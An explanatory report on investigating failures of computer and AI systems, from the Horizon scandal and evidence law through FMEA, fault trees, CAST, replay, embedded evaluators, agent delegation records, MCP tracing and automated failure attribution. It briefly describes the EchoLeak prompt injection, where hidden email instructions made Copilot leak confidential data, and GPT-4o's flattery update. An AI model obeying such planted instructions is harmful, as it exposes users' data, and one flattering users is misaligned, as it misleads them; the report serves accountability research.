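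Many of the losses that Horizon showed did not exist. A High Court case brought by subpostmasters proved that errors in the system had caused such phantom losses, according to the trade magazine Computer Weekly. One fault that the court examined in its December 2019 judgment had come to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The branch received a single delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not close when the person at the counter confirmed the delivery, so they pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded four deliveries. The accounts then showed £32,000 coming in and a shortfall of £24,000. Three of the four entries were false, although nobody had tampered with any of them.

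Horizon had an audit trail. Fujitsu archived the messages from each branch, with checksums to detect later changes and sequence numbers to reveal gaps, and could extract a branch's history at the Post Office's request. These safeguards protected the data only after the software had produced it. The archive could still have helped the defence, because an accountant who saw four identical deliveries within a few minutes would have had good reason to suspect a fault. But when the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it found that in many of the cases the Post Office had never obtained this audit data.

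The High Court also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. Some of the transactions they inserted could look as though the subpostmaster had made them. When assigning responsibility, this is worse than a wrong sum because the record implicates the wrong person. A signature made with a key that only the subpostmaster held would have prevented that confusion, but it would not have prevented the extra deliveries at Dalmellington.

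### The presumption that computers work

The courts' trust in Horizon had a legal basis. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer-produced documents as evidence unless someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted this rule removed. Parliament repealed it after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended repeal in 1997. Courts have since presumed that "mechanical instruments" were in order unless there is evidence to the contrary, and IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) notes that the Law Commission expressly included computers in that term.

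A defendant can rebut the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that once a defendant shows the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the evidence has to prove that the software worked. Subpostmasters could rarely show this. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, discussing the trial of Seema Misra, who was sent to prison in 2010, observes that they were not computer experts and lacked the accounting skills to locate a fault. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence they needed, so the law expected the party with the least access to the system to find the fault in it.

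Bringing back section 69 might not have saved them either. A Fujitsu employee who sincerely believed in Horizon could have told the court that it was operating properly. Some critics of a return to the old rule argue that the existing law would have prevented the convictions if there had been proper disclosure, the prosecutor's duty to hand over material that might help the defence. They may be right about the Post Office, which kept a good deal from the defendants. But disclosure only covers faults that somebody has noticed or records that somebody has kept, and the presumption gives a prosecutor little reason to look for more.

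The government ran a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It wanted any reform to cover software-generated evidence, including AI output, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. The Ministry of Justice was concerned that trials would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked.

In early 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to change the law by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported stricter conditions on computer evidence, partly because of AI and deepfakes. The version that the Lords debated on 10 March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have abolished the presumption. Courts could have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but in other cases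 they would have had to be satisfied that it was reliable. This largely meets the worry about delay, since most breathalyser readings or phone records would go unchallenged.

Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that the minister had written to him about how other countries treat digital evidence. France requires proof that it is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating it. The German approach is the most relevant to Horizon, because authentication would not have revealed the faults in the software. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could contest computer evidence without proper access to the system that produced it (Parallel Parliament). Baroness Chakrabarti, who sponsored the amendment, withdrew it after the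 minister made clear that she preferred to act through court rules.

Those rules have changed slowly. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) show that its members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. They approved draft changes to the rules on hearsay for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The next set of amendments, the Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October and left the hearsay rules unchanged. The draft is also narrower than what the peers had asked for. It is meant to help courts apply two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, one on business documents and one requiring proof that the information people fed into a machine was accurate. The second section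 expressly preserves the presumption that the machine itself worked. That presumption would have been wrong at Dalmellington, where the original entry of £8,000 was correct but Horizon processed it wrongly.

The Post Office is contesting an appeal over Capture, an accounting program that some branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. Lord Beamish, a campaigner, told the Lords that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised the matter, so campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. The defendant in the first case to reach the Court of Appeal has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the outcome. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported that an influential group told the Post Office in June 2026 that there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

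## How do investigators work from a record to the causes of a failure?

Even with a complete and accurate record of events, an investigator still has to explain why they happened. The bank's log alone can't show whether the self-employed builder got bad mortgage advice because of version 1.3 of the chatbot, because of instructions 13 or because of something the builder left out. Engineers who work on aircraft, missiles and medical devices have several methods for finding causes, and the choice of method affects which people investigators examine.

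### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins before anything goes wrong. The US military introduced it in the 1940s, according to *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2022). A team lists the ways each part of a system could fail and works out the causes and effects of each failure. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect with existing checks. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

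Suppose the bank had done this before it released the chatbot.

| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a varying income as steady | 7 | 5 | 8 | 280 |
| Quotes an outdated interest rate | 4 | 7 | 10 | 280 |
| Reveals another customer's details | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |

A later investigator can use this table as evidence that the risk was foreseen. If the head of digital channels read it before signing the waiver, he or she knew that the chatbot might mishandle irregular incomes and that the bank's checks would probably miss the errors.

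The multiplication is harder to defend. The scores are ordinal, so a severity of 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* objects that very different risks can get the same product, as in the first two rows, and that engineers may therefore overlook a dangerous failure. In the bank's table, the most severe failure, the leak of customer details, comes last. If the bank had labelled its top severity level 16 instead of 10, the levels would have stayed in the same order, but the leak would have moved to first place with a product of 288.

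The probability scales add to the problem. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) describes an occurrence scale that runs from below 0.01% to above 5%, so the top score stands for a frequency at least 500 times that of the bottom score. In its example of a model that detects lesions in cancer patients' scans, one failure scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 240. The paper concedes that such scores are subjective because reliable data is often missing. In 2019, the FMEA handbook that American and German car makers share replaced the product with a table that gives priority to severity.

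### Fault trees

FMEA also treats each part separately, so it can miss failures that happen only when several things go wrong together. Fault trees can represent these combinations. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed them in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The investigator starts from the failure and works backwards, listing the events that could have caused each event beneath it. An OR gate joins these causes if any one would have been enough, and an AND gate joins them if all of them had to happen.

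Suppose the bank also had a filter that was meant to block unsuitable recommendations. The tree for the builder's case might look like this:

- The builder receives an unsuitable recommendation (AND)
  - The model produces one (OR)
    - Version 1.3 treats a varying income as steady.
    - Instructions 13 push one product too hard.
    - The builder doesn't mention the varying income, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
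  - The filter lets it through.

The investigator then looks for minimal cut sets, which are combinations of events just enough to produce the failure. Here there are three, each made up of the filter's failure and one of the possible faults above it. If all the events in a set occurred, each counts as a cause under the wider test that Porter and colleagues prefer. The filter's failure is in every set, so it was a cause whatever went wrong in the model. The bank can therefore start questioning the people who built and tested the filter before it knows which other fault occurred.

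A fault tree can also give probabilities. If the three possible faults affect 2%, 1% and 3% of conversations and occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97), or about 5.9%. If the filter misses half of the resulting recommendations, about 2.9% of customers get bad advice. But this assumes that the filter's failures are independent of the model's, which is doubtful here. The bank had no test cases with irregular incomes, so the filter may well fail for exactly the customers whom the model misjudges. In the worst case, the filter would stop nothing and about 5.9% of customers would get bad advice.

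### Why each control failed

An investigator can add "Engineer B opened the chatbot to everyone" to the tree, but the tree can't show why Engineer B thought this was all right. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a method called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) for such questions. In her view, accidents happen when a system's controls, which may include filters, approval rules, managers and regulators, together fail to keep it within safe limits.

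The investigator first identifies the harm and the limits that should have prevented it, then draws a diagram of who controlled whom and what information each controller got back. For each person or group in the diagram, the investigator asks what they were supposed to do, what they did, what they believed at the time and why their actions made sense to them. Finally, the investigator looks for weaknesses that run through the whole organisation, such as poor communication or pressure to release early. Interviews at the bank might produce the following.

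| Who | Duty | What they did | Why it made sense to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team | Test on the kinds of customers the bank serves | Tested only on steady incomes | They took the test cases from old chats, which included few self-employed people |
| Head of digital channels | Limit the risk from missing tests | Signed a waiver until 30 April | Expected the release software to enforce the date |
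| Engineer B | Release only what the bank has approved | Opened the chatbot to everyone on 11 May | The release screen didn't display waivers |
| Model risk committee | Review any increase in risk | Did not review the wider release | Nobody told the committee about it |

Nobody in this table did anything outrageous. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) repeats Leveson's warning that decisions which are each correct in their own limited context can cause a failure when they interact. At the bank, everyone thought someone or something else was watching the waiver's expiry date.

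Leveson wants investigators to stop looking for culprits, because an inquiry that finds one tends to end there. But a CAST table still contains much of what someone assigning blame would need, because it lists each person's duty and what that person knew. The last column is the weakest, because it relies on the memories of people who have a motive to make their actions look sensible. CAST also has no natural stopping point, so an investigator could go on to the bank's directors, its regulator and the model's supplier, until so many people had a part in the failure that nobody feels responsible for it.

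### Replaying a case with one factor changed

CAST explains how the bad advice reached the builder, but not which fault in the model's behaviour produced the advice. To find the fault, the bank can replay the conversation with one factor changed, for example using instructions 12 instead of instructions 13.

A single replay proves little because language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the bank has to run both versions many times. Suppose the model gives unsuitable advice in 60 of 200 replays with instructions 13 and in 20 of 200 with instructions 12. At least two thirds of the bad answers under the new instructions would then not have occurred under the old ones. If the replays match the original conditions, the odds are therefore at least two to one that the builder would not have received unsuitable advice under the old instructions. With only ten replays of each version,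 a difference of three bad answers to one could easily be luck.

Ideally, investigators would reproduce the original answer exactly. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want incident reports to include the exact version of the model and the system, the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is) and the random seed (the number from which software generates its random choices). Even these may not be enough, because servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect how they round numbers. A tiny difference in rounding may change which word the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

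Replay is impossible if the supplier has deleted the model. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This helps only if investigators can access the old model and the software that surrounded it. AI agents are even harder to replay, because web pages, inboxes and prices change after the event. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to record the state of each tool an agent used, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent's actions.

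Changing one factor at a time can also miss causes that work only in combination. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. As Ezell and colleagues recount, the company concluded that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, might together have caused the flattery. An investigator who reversed them one by one might have concluded that none of them was responsible.

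### Frameworks made for AI

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers made the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague request, a tool that is offline or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the term does not imply that agents think as people do. In the builder's case, too few examples of irregular incomes in the training data would be a system factor, and an unclear question would be a contextual factor. If the chatbot had the builder's full income history and ignored most of it, that would be a cognitive error.

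This sorting helps direct questions to the right organisation, since a developer can change the training data and a deployer can restrict the tools. Investigators can do it only if someone releases the evidence. Ezell and colleagues tried it on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers discovered and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant disclose confidential data, without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had followed them for some other reason. To find out, they would have needed the logs, the model's reasoning traces and the records of changes to Copilot's defences. Other researchers are trying to automate the search for the faulty step, but their software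 needs the same evidence.

For this reason, Raji and colleagues want companies to prepare the evidence before release. They propose a five-stage internal audit and illustrate it with an imaginary company that builds a smile detector for photo booths.

1. In scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it might harm.
2. In mapping, they interview the engineers, record who contributed what and begin an FMEA. They notice that the detector may fail for autistic people or for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common.
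3. In artifact collection, they gather the documents on the model and its data, and find that nearly 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. In testing, they try to provoke the failures that the FMEA has identified.
5. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on changes with the engineers, such as more varied training data or a detector that stays off until the customer agrees to it on the screen.

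The auditors keep everything in a design history file. Raji and colleagues borrow the idea from medicine, where US law requires makers of medical devices to keep one. If the product later fails, the file shows who took part, what they foresaw and which risks they accepted. The imaginary company also audits a tool for detecting child abuse, where a mistake could separate a family or leave a child in danger, and that audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

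Raji and colleagues describe internal audits as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which is a poor fit for most software companies. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and may protect its reputation. But these auditors can examine training data and unfinished models, while outside auditors have often had access only to a model's answers.

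### Anthropic's three bugs

Finding the causes of a failure can be hard even with full access. In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. The dates below also draw on InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and on a timeline by FAUN.dev, a news site for developers.

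| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing error begins to send about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long texts |
| 25 August | A wrong setting on some servers begins to corrupt answers |
| 25–26 August | New code for choosing words exposes a hidden compiler bug |
| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads work across servers worsens the routing error |
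| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the wrong setting |
| 4 September | Anthropic corrects the routing and reverses the new code for the Haiku 3.5 model |
| 12 September | Anthropic reverses the new code for the Opus 3 model |
| 16–18 September | The routing correction reaches customers who use Claude through Google's and then Amazon's cloud services |

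Misrouting affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too. As a result, some users had serious problems while others noticed none.

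The wrong setting occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious errors in computer code. The compiler bug was less visible. Claude computes a probability for every next piece of text and picks from the most likely ones. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find these. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, sometimes made that method return the wrong ones. Engineers had unknowingly hidden the fault in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, then removed the workaround the following August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests a server handled together and whether debugging tools were on, so replay was of limited use.

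Anthropic had run its usual tests, including benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had first released changes to small groups of users. The tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and may still answer a test question correctly. The results also varied too much by chance to reveal a small decline. In a fault tree, the three bugs would sit under one OR gate, since each could spoil an answer by itself. But they had different symptoms and affected different models and servers, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's routine change.

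Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic's engineers could not freely read users' conversations unless users had sent them in as feedback, so they often lacked the examples to reproduce a bug. Ezell and colleagues noted the same year that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under that rule, a conversation from 5 August would have been due for deletion on 4 September, the day the company corrected the routing.

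Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, announced on 12 September that the company had found the causes. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, tests in more places and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Mike Hearn, a software engineer quoted by InfoQ, criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code, and thought Anthropic was relying too much on broad evaluations of the model. His criticism is fair in the case of the compiler bug, since a direct check of the method for finding the most likely words would have had a better chance of exposing the bug than a benchmark.

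### Can one inquiry both teach and blame?

Anthropic's report explains the bugs in detail but does not name the people who removed the workaround or approved the change of 29 August. Many software companies leave out such names because engineers who fear punishment may hide their mistakes. But someone who has lost money or been injured may think those names are the main thing an inquiry should provide.

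Civil aviation largely separates finding the causes of an accident from assigning blame for it. Under international rules, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, and federal law forbids using its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Under the board's regulations, this ban covers its conclusions about probable cause but not its investigators' factual reports, which lawyers can use.

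Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can also report near misses to a system run by the space agency NASA. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator does not use a report to punish its sender unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the regulator hears of it from someone else.

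Supporters of separation argue that people will not volunteer information that a court may later use against them. AI companies depend heavily on such voluntary reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper also notes that the AI industry has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses. Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about liability discourages organisations from documenting incidents fully. If Engineer B had noticed in April that the release screen hid waivers, a protected channel for reporting the problem might have led to a repair before anyone got bad advice.

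Critics reply that secrecy can shield companies. In aviation, a public agency investigates accidents, can compel people to hand over evidence, and publishes its findings. An AI company that reviews its own failure works in private and decides what to release. If a legislature kept such reviews out of court, the bank could put its most damaging discoveries in the review, and the builder, like the subpostmasters, would have to find the fault without help. Liability also gives a company a financial reason to prevent further failures.

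The aviation rules suggest a reasonable compromise. A law could protect voluntary reports and investigators' opinions while leaving logs, test results and approvals open to courts. This would not settle every case, because what employees tell a CAST investigator about their reasons is useful both for preventing failures and for assigning blame. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, for example, a safety inquiry and a criminal case dealt with the same events. Aviation also does not prove that this protection works. Raji and colleagues put the rate of commercial airline accidents at one in two million flights, but they credit years of joint effort by manufacturers, airlines and governments, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from protected reports.

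### Who controls the evidence

A right to see the logs does little to help investigators if the company that holds them decides what to point out. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

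Cruise had video of the dragging. In meetings with officials the next day, its employees tried to play the video but did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing that part. Cruise also left the dragging out of its initial reports to the federal road safety agency. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million over its reporting, and a criminal fine of $500,000 for submitting a false report.

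Omitting the dragging left the human driver, who had fled the scene, as the obvious culprit. Investigators who knew about the dragging also had to ask who had designed and tested software that could move a car with a person underneath.

One remedy is to have outsiders examine AI systems before anything goes wrong. UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021), from a computing institute at the University of Maryland, describes a proposal by Gregory Falco, Ben Shneiderman and colleagues for yearly independent audits of AI systems, modelled on financial audits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that outsiders need to work inside AI companies, with the same access as employees. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.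 According to Apollo, tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it would give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company acknowledged that it needed to be publicly accountable, but said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not veto METR's conclusions.

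Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed what these terms meant in practice. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to say which conclusions depended on the redacted material. Unlike officials in the Cruise case, readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it shows.

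OpenAI's terms are stricter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and other misbehaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides on any request for further access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

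Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it broke that promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more staff.

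The limits on conversations may matter most for assigning responsibility, because logs rarely show what a manager knew or which warnings were ignored, and employees can often tell investigators. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting that nobody recorded. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but it may not publish the engineer's account.

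## Can a failure be traced through a chain of AI agents to a person?

The mortgage chatbot only answered questions, so the bank's investigators could start from a single conversation. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, change data on other computers and hand parts of its task to other agents, called sub-agents. If a file disappears from the bank's server at the end of such a chain, investigators have to trace the loss back through each agent to the people who set the agents to work.

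Kurtz and Krawiecka give several reasons why it is hard to trace a failure through a chain of agents to a person. Each time an agent uses a tool, such as a database or email account, it acts with real access rights. It can take many steps without checking with a person, so a series of individually permitted steps may have a combined result that nobody approved. Agents also pass instructions and passwords to other agents, usually without cryptographically verifying who is asking, and often nobody has decided who is responsible for the result.

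The server's log may not show that an agent was involved. Agents often log in with an employee's account or a shared team key. If the agent used an employee's account, the log will list that employee as the person who deleted the file, which can easily put them in a moral crumple zone. If it used a shared key, any of the team's members or agents could have deleted the file.

### What a delegation record contains

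To avoid this confusion, the bank needs to add a delegation record to the audit trail each time a person or an agent hands over a task. Each record should identify the agent and its version, the person or firm it acts for, the limits of its authority, the task this one came from, and the outcome.

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to delete temporary files from the folder where the bank keeps its chatbot tests. The agent passes the job to a sub-agent, which deletes the only copy of the test results for version 1.3. The records might look like this.

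| Task | Handed over by | Carried out by | On behalf of | Came from | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyst | Agent A, version 4 | Analyst | – | Delete temporary files in the test folder, until 18:00 | Created task 2 |
| 2 | Agent A | Sub-agent B, version 2 | Analyst | Task 1 | Delete any file over 90 days old in the test folder, until 18:00 | Created task 3 |
| 3 | Sub-agent B | File server | Analyst | Task 2 | Same as task 2 | Deleted the test results at 14:32 |

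Investigators can trace the deletion from task 3 to task 2, then to task 1 and the analyst. The authority column shows that the error occurred when Agent A passed on permission to delete any old file, although the analyst had allowed the deletion of temporary files only. A log containing only the analyst's username would have implicated the analyst, whereas these records count in the analyst's favour.

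The table doesn't show how Agent A could pass on more authority than it had received. Perhaps an administrator had given it a key that opened every file in the folder, so the limit to temporary files existed only in the wording of the task. Investigators would then need to talk to that administrator and to the company that built Agent A. If the key had worked only for temporary files, the server would have refused task 3.

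An agent's identity also has to be hard to fake. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs the requests it sends to websites, so a site can check that a request came from that agent. Like SPIFFE's program identities, the signature doesn't show which customer the agent was acting for.

Some sub-agents exist for only a few seconds, so they need temporary credentials and a record that outlasts them. Other agents keep running long after the person who started them has logged off or left the company. Someone must decide in advance whether such an agent's authority then expires or passes to a colleague. Otherwise, the trail may end at a person who no longer had any control.

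Several organisations may have to contribute to the records. An agent's developer has to build the logging, because only the developer can make the software record the plans it followed and rejected, the tools it called and the information it relied on. The developer should also give users a readable list of what the agent did for them. The deployer then adapts the logging to how it uses the agent, protects the logs from tampering and sets up alerts for unusual activity.

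When agents from different firms work together, keeping their records consistent falls to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that assigns tasks to agents and collects the results. Otherwise, the same task might be logged as task 2 in the bank's records and request 88213 in a supplier's, and nobody could match the two entries.

### Tracing in the Model Context Protocol

A shared technical standard would make such matching easier. Many agents reach other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI applications to connect to tools and data. In September 2026, the privacy professionals' association IAPP published Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*. Duraphe welcomed a new option that lets companies centrally control which agents may use which systems, but reported that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing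 and logging.

The latest version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026, sets out how a request can carry trace identifiers, one for the whole job and another for the step that sent the request. If every program passes these identifiers on and records its own steps, a trace can follow a tool call from the user's application through every later system and appear as a single tree, according to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

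However, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal behind this change only sets the names and format of the identifiers. It doesn't require anyone to send or store them. MCP's official software kit for the Ruby programming language, described in Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, passes the identifiers along unchanged but leaves developers to connect them to a tracing system. The identifiers also don't show who started the job or what that person allowed.

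The July version of MCP no longer gives each connection a session number, which investigators could have used to group related requests. Each request now carries the name and version of the program that sent it, which identifies the software but not its user. The new version also recommends that developers of new software use OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, instead of MCP's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year. This makes sense for engineers who already use OpenTelemetry, but it leaves each company to decide what to record.

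MCP's maintainers know about these problems. In their March 2026 roadmap, they listed audit trails among the difficulties companies were running into, and said that most solutions would probably be optional extensions. In the November version, they conceded that MCP's system for granting access assumes a person at a browser, and that many servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. They want sub-agents to receive narrower authority than the agents that create them. They plan to release the next version of MCP on 30 March 2027. Until then, at least, a bank that wants delegation records like those in the table has to build them on top of MCP.

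### Finding the failed step automatically

An agent's records can contain far more text than a person wants to read, so researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, which means finding which step, and which component or agent, caused a task to fail. They usually give a language model the transcript of a failed task and ask it to identify the step.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, attribute a failed task to the earliest "decisive error" in its transcript. A mistaken action is a decisive error if the task would have succeeded had that action been replaced with a correct one, with every earlier action left unchanged and every later action adjusted to be correct too. This is close to a but-for test on a single step.

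Researchers score an attempt in two main ways. Step accuracy is the share of transcripts in which a method identifies exactly the right step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right agent. Suppose a search agent acts at steps 2, 5 and 8, and the decisive error is at step 5. A method that identifies step 8 has found the right agent but the wrong step.

To measure both, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents. The tasks were real-world questions that often required searching the web. In most of the systems, an algorithm assembled the team of agents, and the transcripts had at most 10 steps. The longer transcripts, with up to 130 steps, came from Magentic-One, which engineers designed by hand.

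Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures, or a little under half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first answers and settled these by discussion, so even the official answers are partly matters of judgement.

Zhang and colleagues compared three methods, mainly using the model GPT-4o. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole transcript and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a decisive mistake. In binary search, it picks the half of the transcript that it labels as containing the error, and repeats this with that half until one step remains. The table averages results from tests in which the model was given the correct answer to the original question and tests in which it was not.

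| Method | Agent accuracy, short transcripts | Step accuracy, short transcripts | Agent accuracy, long transcripts | Step accuracy, long transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 20.3% | 44.0% | 6.9% |

Reading everything at once helped the model find the right agent, probably because it could compare what all the agents had done. But in short transcripts, this method was worse than guessing at finding the right step. Going step by step was better at finding the step in long transcripts, but it used about five times as much text and was still wrong more than nine times out of ten. On the longest transcripts, the step accuracy of all three methods fell to almost zero.

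The methods were more useful for large numbers of failures. On the long transcripts, all three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. That would help a developer decide what to repair first, but a customer who has been harmed needs to know what happened in their own case.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on transcripts from the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest step accuracy on short transcripts, at 52.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest on long ones, at 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the responsible agent, with 66.7% on short transcripts and 82.1% on long ones. The scores on long transcripts may overstate this ability, because a model that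 simply names the web-browsing agent will often be right.

These figures are quite uncertain. Zheng and colleagues do not give the size of their test sets, but all their percentages fit 63 short transcripts and 28 long ones. The best models would then have found the right step in 33 of the short transcripts and 11 of the long ones. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 40% to 64% for the short transcripts and about 24% to 58% for the long ones. In each group, the runner-up found one step fewer, so the results don't establish which model is best. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so some of the newer models may have seen parts of it in training.

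A model can contain information about which step failed even when its written answer is wrong. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to find the failing step from a model's internal activity. For one small model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the step in 47.6% of short transcripts, compared with 14.3% for the best method of asking the model directly. Probes might therefore make attribution more accurate with less computation. But a probe only gives each step a score, and an employee accused of causing a failure could reasonably ask for an explanation as well.

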